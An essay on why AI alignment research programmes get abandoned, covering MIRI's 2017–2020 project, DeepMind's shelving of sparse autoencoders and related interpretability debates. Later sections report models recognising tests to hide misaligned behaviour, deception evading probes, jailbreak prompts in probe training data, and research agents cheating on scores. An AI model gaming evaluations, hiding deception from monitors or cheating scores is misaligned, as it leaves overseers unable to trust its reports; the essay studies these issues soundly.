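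Soares called the immediate aim "deconfusion", meaning being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity. In 1700 even the best mathematicians were confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity. Later mathematicians worked out better concepts, so a student today can avoid that confusion. Soares thought AI researchers were still confused about what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal.

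Deconfusion is hard to measure. Soares admitted that, for the moment, people had to judge it mostly from abstract arguments, with few working demonstrations. Lakatos's test doesn't help much either, because the research was not meant to predict new facts.

MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private unless someone made a specific case for releasing them. Soares worried that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He had also found that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to weigh that danger first. He expected the policy to reduce feedback from outsiders and make it harder for donors to tell whether the work deserved support. But he was confident about the research, and wrote that nobody involved expected it "to die soon".

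### Steady progress, few results

The next reports were hopeful, but all mentioned delay. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) described progress as steady and significant but much slower than the staff would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software.

MIRI (2019) published a longer assessment by Soares in December, in which he said that he felt less confused every week. For instance, the researchers would notice that order theory, the mathematics of how things can be ranked, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. But Soares had expected more exciting results by then, and he was disappointed by how much time he had spent shoring up his own frameworks. He still expected such results "reasonably soon", and he argued, much as Feyerabend might have in favour of waiting a little longer, that research of this kind often goes years without a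 sizeable result.

By then MIRI had added eight researchers in two years and hoped to add about ten more by the end of 2021. Its yearly spending had risen from just below $2.1 million in 2017 (MIRI, *2017 in review*, 2018) to around $6 million. Donors were becoming more hesitant. The December fundraiser brought in about $601,000 against a target of $1 million. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists the secrecy among several possible reasons for the shortfall, because some donors had objected to the policy or felt they lacked the data to judge the work.

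In December 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on the 2017 directions (MIRI, 2020), and Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

MIRI reported spending $7.7 million in 2020, after forecasting slightly more than $7.4 million. Both figures cover the whole institute, including the cost of moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic, so the project cost less. A shortage of money does not explain the decision to stop. Donors had given about $6.4 million that year, and MIRI chose not to hold a winter fundraiser until its plans were firmer.

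### The argument from a deadline

Soares did not know why the project had failed. He thought MIRI might have done the work badly, the subject might be inherently difficult, or the underlying theory might be flawed. This is much like the Duhem problem, with the researchers' skill and the subject's difficulty as the auxiliary assumptions.

Whether to abandon the agenda depends on why it failed. If MIRI carried out the work badly, somebody should try again with better methods. If the theory was flawed, that is a reason to abandon it. If the subject itself is the difficulty, a different approach may face it too, and abandoning the agenda would gain little.

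Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope in the theory, and thought that someone might rescue the project by finding out what had gone wrong. He decided to stop anyway because of time. He wrote that the field of alignment "is working under a deadline", so researchers whose work is going slowly enough should give up and turn to projects with a real chance of success. His argument runs roughly as follows:

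1. The research achieves its purpose only if it is ready before anyone builds the first AGI.
2. At its present pace it will probably not be ready by then.
3. Researchers who stop now have a better chance of finding something that will be.
4. They should therefore stop and look elsewhere.

The argument holds even if the theory is true and has no rival. Feyerabend's question about waiting a little longer also has an answer he did not consider, which is that the result will be of no use after a certain date.

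The assumption that late work is useless fits this project better than most, because MIRI wanted the first AGI to rest on new foundations, which would be of little use once AGI had been built without them. Partial results might still have helped other researchers, and MIRI thought it might reuse some of the theory in later plans. But it had published very little of the work, so few outsiders could benefit.

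The deadline had also been a difficulty from the start. In 2017 MIRI's staff had reasoned that if AGI came soon, it would probably resemble existing machine-learning systems. A project to replace the basis of those systems would then have very little time. MIRI answered that improving existing systems would not make them transparent enough to align, so a different approach was worth trying even if it was unlikely to succeed. That is a reasonable defence of starting the project, but with so little time, slow progress was a serious problem well before 2020.

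The claim that the work would not be ready in time is harder to assess, because Soares gave no date for AGI and no estimate of how long the project still needed. If AGI was unlikely before 2035, as in some of MIRI's scenarios, the researchers had about fifteen years left and had used fewer than four. Soares may have had good reasons to expect AGI earlier, or to think that the work needed several decades, but he did not state them.

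The weakest step in Soares's argument is the assumption that something else had a better chance. MIRI had no particular alternative in mind and was still, in its own words, regrouping and searching for plans. As the wind-farm example showed, a search is worthwhile only if it is likely enough to find something that can succeed in the time left. Even a rough estimate of that likelihood would have made his argument stronger. MIRI did not later find another technical approach to put at the centre of its work. That doesn't prove he was wrong to stop, since the old project might have produced nothing either.

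### The staff, and agent foundations

Some of the people who had worked on the project left MIRI because it was moving away from the work that suited them. Others stayed and tried to rescue the 2017 research, while a third group explored different ideas. This resembles the split in the invented laboratory.

MIRI was still working on agent foundations in 2020, when it gave up the project it had announced in 2017. Agent foundations, which MIRI set out in its first research agenda in 2014, is the study of how an agent should reason and make decisions when it is itself a small part of the world it is reasoning about. MIRI (2017) had said that it would continue this research while exploring the new directions. People often say that MIRI gave up agent foundations in 2020. The mistake is easy to make because MIRI had described the 2017 project as continuous with the older research and as a new approach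 to the same sort of problem.

MIRI called two pieces of theory of this kind its most interesting public work of 2020. Scott Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames. The usual model of an agent assumes a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings, but in Garrabrant's framework the boundary depends on how we choose to divide up the situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses you are considering.

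MIRI had cut back a different agenda in 2017, on aligning advanced machine-learning systems. It still thought the problems important, but found them less tractable than those in its other agendas. That was an ordinary comparative decision, whereas in 2020 MIRI cut back its largest project without claiming that anything else was going better.

### From research to policy

The search for a new approach lasted about two years. MIRI scaled back alignment research from late 2020, re-evaluated its strategy in 2021 and 2022, and began to move into communications and governance in 2023, according to its end-of-2024 update (MIRI 2024). In January 2024 it announced that policy and communications would come ahead of research. In a communications strategy published later, MIRI (2024) said it wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It did not expect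 this to be easy, but thought it was the most viable path.

In 2020 Soares had used the argument from a deadline against one project. By 2024 MIRI applied it to the whole field, holding that alignment research, including its own, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. This time it had an alternative, which was to try to postpone the deadline. The seabird laboratory could similarly have asked the energy company to delay its wind farm.

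A campaign to halt AI development is a rival use of MIRI's time, although it offers no rival theory of how to align an AI. A rival use of time is enough for a decision about what to pursue. If the campaign succeeded, researchers would have more time, and slow research, perhaps including the 2017 project, would be worth more again. The change of strategy therefore looks more like shelving the technical problem than giving it up.

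Shelving a programme can still do lasting damage if the people who know the work disperse. MIRI closed its agent foundations team in mid-2024, four years after the date people often give. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that discussions leading to the closure took up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and that grant applications and job hunting did so afterwards. One reader, commenting on a MIRI newsletter (2024), had at first thought the closure a very bad move, because this kind of theory might be critical later if AI could help with the research. After talking to the team, the reader decided that the researchers would be better off raising their own money than staying in an organisation that had little hope in their work.

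MIRI has kept to its new course. In December 2025, MIRI (2025) described a communications team and a governance team, and said that it still supported a small amount of in-house technical alignment research. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a June newsletter, repeats the call for a global halt and introduces a daily AI news and commentary service. In early December 2026, the latest posts on MIRI's website were about policy and public outreach, including a memo on China's statements about AI governance and an offer of free copies of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

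### MIRI and the replacement claim

The answers to the four questions asked of the earlier programmes are mixed here. The 2017 project was more than a single hypothesis, since it had a core assumption, that people could build powerful AI on transparent foundations without gradient descent, and a plan for testing ideas in software. It was MIRI's largest research effort for several years. MIRI treated it as separate from its wider research on agents, which continued. A defender of the replacement claim could call the project one branch of that wider research, but could say the same about almost any programme.

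Researchers at MIRI gave up work on the agenda more than they gave up belief in it. Soares no longer expected the project to succeed in time, but he did not say that its theory was false, and some of his colleagues carried on. A MIRI newsletter described the change as "scaling back", which is more accurate than saying the institute abandoned the project. Kelvin's break with vortex atoms was more complete, because he gave up the idea as well as the work.

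Other approaches to alignment were available. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher, published an overview comparing the strengths and weaknesses of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. These were rivals in the sense used for the earlier cases. But MIRI's leaders had been pessimistic about most such proposals before their own project failed, and they remained so afterwards. They expected their next plans to differ from anything popular elsewhere. Considering rival proposals without being persuaded by any of them does not satisfy the replacement claim.

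In 2020, MIRI continued to search for a way to align AI. By 2024, it had shelved most of its own technical work, but it still wanted someone to solve the alignment problem before anyone built AI smarter than people.

The case therefore counts against Lakatos's definition of rejection as ceasing to work on a programme, at least for the leaders who moved their main efforts elsewhere. It has much less bearing on Kuhn's claim, because Kuhn was writing about mature sciences. Alignment had no theory that reliably predicted anything, and alignment researchers in general had never accepted MIRI's project as the way to solve the problem.

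MIRI was also only one institute in the field. While it regrouped, researchers elsewhere continued with the approaches it had rejected, so the field always had a line of work. The small number of people involved would not by itself disqualify the case. MIRI expected to have a research team of 20 in early 2020, not all of them on the 2017 project, but the vortex theory had few supporters too. The vortex theorists, however, published their work, so a physicist in another city could read J. J. Thomson's calculations, find a mistake, or carry on after Thomson had stopped. Hardly anyone outside MIRI could do that with the 2017 research, so a decision by a few leaders came close to ending it everywhere.

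Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether MIRI's leaders decided well. The published record consists largely of their own impressions. In 2019 Soares felt steadily less confused and expected results before long, but by 2020 he had lost hope. Without seeing the work, an outsider cannot tell whether he gave up a sound theory too early or should have stopped in 2018. MIRI had been more open about agent foundations. It published predictions of how much progress it would make in each area, then scored itself on a scale from 1 to 5. For one area in 2017, it had predicted a 1 and gave itself a 4. Readers could at least compare these scores with the papers.

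Lakatos wanted scientists who stay with a failing programme to keep an honest public record, and those who leave have at least as much reason to keep one. Soares was candid about the failure, but another group with the same idea would learn from his account only that MIRI had spent more than three years on it and been disappointed, not which approaches had failed. That group might spend three years trying them again.

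## Alignment agendas, 2024 to 2026: stop now or wait for a successor

MIRI's leaders gave up a project that hardly anyone outside the institute could examine. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a major line of alignment research, and published the experiments that had helped persuade it to do so. The team studies the numbers inside neural networks to work out how the networks reach their answers. SAEs are a method for splitting a network's internal activity into features that people may be able to understand.

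### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are mostly words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that the team studied, the list has 3,584 numbers. Most of them mean little by themselves, because networks seem to spread each concept over many numbers, which lets them store many more concepts than a layer has numbers.

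An SAE is a separate network that rewrites the list. It turns the activations x into a much longer list f of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then uses f to build x̂, a copy of x. A computer trains the SAE to keep this sum small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features in f that are not zero)

The squared term measures how far the copy is from the original. The other term penalises the SAE for using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In one set of experiments, the team gave an SAE about 131,000 features. Researchers then look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and try to identify what those passages share, such as a question mark.

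Researchers hoped that these features would be the concepts the network uses, including some that nobody had thought to look for. If they were, researchers could tell whether a model was deceiving its users by looking for the relevant feature instead of trusting the model's answers. But nobody has a list of a network's true concepts to check the features against. Researchers mostly measured progress by how closely an SAE could copy the activations with a given number of features, and they did not know how close a copy had to be before it was useful.

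### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) judged SAEs by a practical task. They reasoned that if the method was going to help with very hard problems later, it should already make something new possible. The task was to detect when a user wants help with something harmful, and they compared SAEs with a much simpler method, the linear probe. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Training sets the weights using prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless.

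The team expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use all 3,584 numbers, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training prompts. A probe limited to a few SAE features should have less opportunity to do so.

The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply, such as asking it to play a character. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked the model only to count its words. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that were not in the training set.

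They scored each probe by the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe with a single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. With about 20 features it fitted them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Further training of the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

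The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. Performance fell by at most about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but with the original SAEs it fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAEs were evidently losing information that mattered for the task.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. The team had inspected SAE features and noticed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by spotting question marks. They cleaned the data, which presumably improved the linear probe too.

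### Why did the SAEs fail?

Smith and colleagues suggested four possible explanations:

- Harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, so even a perfect SAE could not isolate it.
- The SAEs learned the right concepts, but not cleanly.
- Some of the right concepts are missing from the SAEs.
- The SAEs represent accidental patterns in the data just as well as the real signal.

This is the Duhem problem again, since the failure has several possible explanations. If the SAEs were incomplete or badly trained, better ones might succeed, but if harmful intent is not a simple combination of concepts, the method may have a fundamental limit. The team guessed that several explanations were partly true. In hindsight, they were also unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the basic idea that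 a network's activity consists of readable features.

It was better evidence about how to spend the team's time. The team wrote that its own result alone would not have been enough to change direction, but other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for removing knowledge from models and for steering their behaviour. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs clearly beat simple methods. Repeated failures can support this argument even if each one can be explained separately.

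Not all of this evidence was independent. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions about probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, but Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both studies. But in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the group wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win", and that SAEs had kept looking promising until they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

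The DeepMind team stopped prioritising basic research on SAEs "for the moment". They thought the field had probably invested too much in the method, but that some people should keep working on it. They said they might return if they saw an especially important and workable research direction, or significant progress on the method's main faults. This was a more careful shelving than most, because the team said publicly what would make them reconsider.

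### Were linear probes a rival?

Linear probes were a rival to SAEs by any standard for detecting harmful requests, because they did the same job better and with fewer resources. But to train a probe for harmful intent, researchers must first suspect that such intent matters and collect examples of it. An SAE needs no labelled examples, so it can find things that nobody was looking for.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) sometimes revealed things that researchers were not looking for. Researchers using SAEs to study why models invent facts found features that seemed to show whether a model had information about a person or thing. Changing these features could make the model invent an answer instead of responding that it lacked the information, or do the reverse. Simpler methods can also do some of this exploratory work. Kantamneni and colleagues found accidental patterns in datasets by looking at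 the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

Probes could not serve the larger aim of listing all of a network's concepts. The team did not claim they could, and it changed its aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working directly on problems that matter for making AGI safe. They asked whether this was just giving up and answered, "In a strictly technical sense yes". Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead.

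The team had a rival to SAEs for one task, but no other way to achieve the original aim. The replacement claim therefore holds for this team as a claim about which tool they use to detect something they have already defined, but not as a claim about which aim they work towards.

### The method after March 2025

The same team went on making SAEs. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (2025) releases SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying that the work took about 110 petabytes of storage and trained over a trillion parameters. The team put in this much effort even though it had given SAEs lower priority. Few university groups could afford to repeat the work, so the release made it much easier for others to continue research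 on SAEs.

Others continued to work on SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple methods for steering, one of the uses for which results had looked discouraging in 2025. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares a new method for finding concepts with six kinds of SAE, partly on 113 classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had used. The new method still describes activations with a few features, so it is closer to a new version of the programme than to a rival.

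*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from October 2026, finds that the good and bad results for classification need not conflict. The studies differed in how they combined information across tokens, which features they chose and what they compared SAEs with. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave ordinary probes a better way to combine tokens, the apparent advantage of SAEs shrank. The DeepMind team has no obvious reason to regret its decision, since it had predicted that SAEs would remain useful in some situations.

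### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, and gave it four years to find a way of controlling AI much smarter than people. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then use many copies of it. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when both leaders left.

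Neither OpenAI nor Leike gave a failed research result as the reason. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its priorities for some time, that products had come before safety, and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its other research groups. The company's decision to stop supporting the work in its existing form is not evidence of whether the approach was promising.

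Leike took the research agenda to Anthropic, another AI company. One of the agenda's questions was how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it, a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave this question to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another former member of the OpenAI team, were co-authors. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision would otherwise lose, after 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000.

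Counts of abandoned programmes should follow the questions people work on rather than what happens to their teams. When one team dissolved in 2024, its researchers only changed employers, so counting dissolved teams would wrongly record the end of their agenda. DeepMind's interpretability team kept its name and most of its skills but gave up its central aim, and the same count would miss that change.

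### If everyone leaves

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who had also been on the Superalignment team, argued for continuing in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a few days after the DeepMind team announced its new aim. He thinks future AI will probably be very different from today's models, so a safety method that works for reasons nobody understands may stop working without warning. He compares full understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer watch software run step by step instead of guessing at the fault from a few printed messages.

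One reader added that simpler methods may only work up to a point, because training a model until a probe no longer finds deception may only teach the model to hide it. The reader hoped that a full understanding would be harder to fool. Gao wrote that full understanding might not even be possible, but that research is for big bets with big rewards.

Another reader doubted that the aim made sense, arguing that an AI contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and that to be sure of any answer about it, you would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else. The reader still liked most of the research Gao described and wanted the field to keep doing it. The DeepMind team also wrote that ambitious work should remain one bet among several.

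The two sides therefore disagree less about whether the old line of research should survive than about how many people it needs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that the next researcher choosing a topic usually pick a practical one. That is good advice only if enough people are already doing ambitious work, which the team admitted was "pretty hard to tell". If every group reasons this way without knowing what the others are doing, they could all abandon ambitious work at once. That did not happen in this case, and groups could reduce the risk with little effort by announcing their departures, as this team did.

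### Lost skills and later successors

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, worried that younger researchers may give up on a fundamental theory of intelligence before they know what making progress towards one would feel like. Many older researchers have also lost hope of such a theory, he wrote, but they at least know what they have given up. He later clarified that he was mainly criticising other parts of AI safety, and that he thought the DeepMind team's new approach was more principled than those.

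Nobody can store that kind of knowledge in a file. The trained SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 will still work in ten years, but a newcomer cannot learn from them which failures are worth a second look. The DeepMind team answers that its people's skills transfer to other problems. That is true of skills such as designing a careful experiment on a network's activations, but less clearly true of knowing why a particular SAE design went wrong, which people forget if they stop working on it.

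Gao also expects the old line of research to lead to better methods. In 2022 researchers traced how a small model performed one simple language task, and their explanation needed more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels. Gao's group has since explained tasks of similar difficulty with about six channels and neurons. This comparison makes the improvement look larger than it is, as he partly concedes, because his group trained new models to be easy to understand, whereas the older study explained an existing one.

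Progress of this kind is a good reason for somebody to continue, but it does not show that the DeepMind team should have. A few people's work can lead to a successor, and Gao continued after the team left. The argument for staying would be much stronger if the old line needed expensive equipment that only one group had. SAEs for large models nearly meet that condition, so releasing them did more for a possible successor than keeping several researchers on the subject might have.

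### Two weeks, or ten years

The most common argument for stopping is that researchers are scarce. Wen and colleagues write that alignment has far more exciting research directions than researchers. Nanda and colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly value work that is useful sooner, because they think AGI could arrive in two to five years.

They also answer Feyerabend's question of why not wait a little longer. Before exploring an idea, they set a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then look for a concrete test of what they have found. If they cannot find one, they may extend the limit once, and after that they recommend stopping. The limit applies to a single approach, so researchers may try another on the same problem. The length is arbitrary, but with any limit they have to decide whether to continue instead of continuing by default.

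A short limit can also end good work. The DeepMind team describes a project, supported by Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, on what makes a chatbot behave like an assistant. The researchers spent a month or two exploring without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the assistant character. They might have found nothing if they had looked for a test from the beginning. Nanda and colleagues reply that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more left to discover. That may be true, but most researchers probably think they have good judgement too.

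Ngo also objected to the ten-year horizon. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within a decade. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Ngo's examples have the same weakness as Kuhn's, because he chose them knowing how they ended. To judge the horizon fairly, we would also need to know about the people who followed their curiosity for thirty years and found nothing.

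A team that stops a programme can still do research. The DeepMind team planned to study how training changes a model, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. This work may produce useful results even if it never leads to a new method for understanding models completely. The team had definite topics to start with, which MIRI lacked in 2020.

### False assurance

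A failing method can also do harm if people trust it. Smith and colleagues describe how a useless SAE could look excellent. Most of its features might each respond to one pair of words, which is easy to understand, while a few unintelligible features did all the reconstruction of the activations. The average feature would still score well for readability because most features are readable. They recommend giving more weight to features that activate often, which would reveal the problem.

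Simple methods can mislead in the same way. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that works only when a model openly writes that it should lie. It could pass every test and still miss strategic deception. A probe may also detect information in the activations that has no influence on what the model does. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses SAEs to investigate this problem.

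Ordinary tests of behaviour failed this way in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, because it had become good at recognising tests. When Lindsey's group weakened this awareness by subtracting a direction from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing only two prompts, and SAEs did no better. The DeepMind team noted that the direction might itself have contained something related to bad behaviour, which would confound the result, but did not think it had.

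The risk of false assurance is a strong reason not to use a method to decide whether a model is safe, but a much weaker reason to stop studying the method, because researchers who look for its faults are the most likely to discover that it misleads. Smith and colleagues recommended looking for such faults in SAEs instead of continuing to try to reconstruct a model's activations slightly more accurately with slightly fewer features.

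### May a successor change the question?

The DeepMind team says it wanted complete understanding only to help AGI go well, and it now thinks it can do that without complete understanding. The team has no successor that answers the old question, but practical interpretability could qualify if a successor may answer a different question that serves the same purpose.

*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, a comment, questions whether pragmatic interpretability serves the same purpose as complete understanding. Complete understanding might have guaranteed that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly. Pragmatic interpretability improves existing safety methods, but the writer does not see how it could change the overall situation in the same way. The team could fairly answer that a guarantee protects no one if nobody can produce it, but the team has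 nothing else to offer people who need such a guarantee.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that if interpretability has to beat simple methods on practical tasks, researchers will keep whatever passes that test, even if it explains nothing. Gao would rather measure understanding itself, for example by replacing a network's activations with ones predicted from a written explanation and checking whether the model still works. But he says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones. The strictest measures therefore can't help researchers decide which technique to drop.

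Kuhn wrote that supporters of rival paradigms disagree about which problems a paradigm must solve, so requiring a successor to answer exactly the old question would be too strict. But if any new question were acceptable, a laboratory could replace research on bird navigation with research on sick chicks and call it a successor. A reasonable compromise is to ask what people needed the old answer for. Practical interpretability can replace SAEs where people needed to detect deception or harmful intent, but it leaves the question open for Gao and others where people needed a guarantee.

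### How well can researchers judge a proposal?

Both sides assume that somebody can tell which research is promising. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this for AI safety in *TASTE*. They had an AI model write 135 research proposals and asked ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each proposal. When two of them compared proposals for the same question, they agreed on which was better only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

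Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. The final test has 92 pairs that one confident researcher scored at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of them, and nearly all the other models scored close to chance.

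One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which is hardly enough to form a considered opinion. Even where they agreed, they may have been wrong, since nobody has carried out the proposals to see which succeed. A proposal for a new project is also much easier to describe than the prospects of an agenda with years of results behind it.

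A field should be slow to let one team's judgement close a whole line of research, though this is an inference that Baig and colleagues did not test. If experienced people often disagree about a proposal, a few of them will probably stay optimistic about an old line, and the field loses little by letting them continue. But the same disagreement makes it harder to show that the old line deserves any particular share of the money, and anyone who argues that nobody can judge which research is promising cannot consistently claim that SAEs are promising.

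### Faster and cheaper research

Two other findings from 2026 bear on how much time is left and what is lost by continuing an old research programme. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up AI development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

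Suppose AGI was six years away at the old pace of AI development, and an alignment project also needed six years. If development becomes twice as fast, AGI is three years away, and the project will be late unless it also becomes twice as fast. Acceleration is therefore an argument against slow lines of research only if they don't speed up too.

Some alignment research is speeding up. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, inventing and testing training methods. Their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. These methods also reduced the bad behaviour on a test the agents had never seen.

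Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, each of whom had up to eight hours to develop one. The agents' best methods did better than the researchers' ideas, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each kind of behaviour. Chen and colleagues therefore present the result as a reason to divide the work between people and agents. They also caught and excluded cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts, such as resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

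An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, the same as about six and a half hours of one researcher's time, not counting the computers that train the models. At these prices, a field could afford to have agents keep trying new versions of a method that most researchers have abandoned. None of these studies tried this, so the claim that it would work is an inference.

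Automated research would work best where there is a clear measure of success. For example, agents could test hundreds of new SAE designs on the 113 classification tasks. But *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that handing alignment research to AI agents could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents are not attempting sabotage. The risk is greatest where only human judgement can catch a mistake. Deciding whether a network's activity really consists of readable concepts takes that kind of judgement, so an agent's report of success would still need to be checked by someone who remembers how earlier SAEs had looked better than they were.
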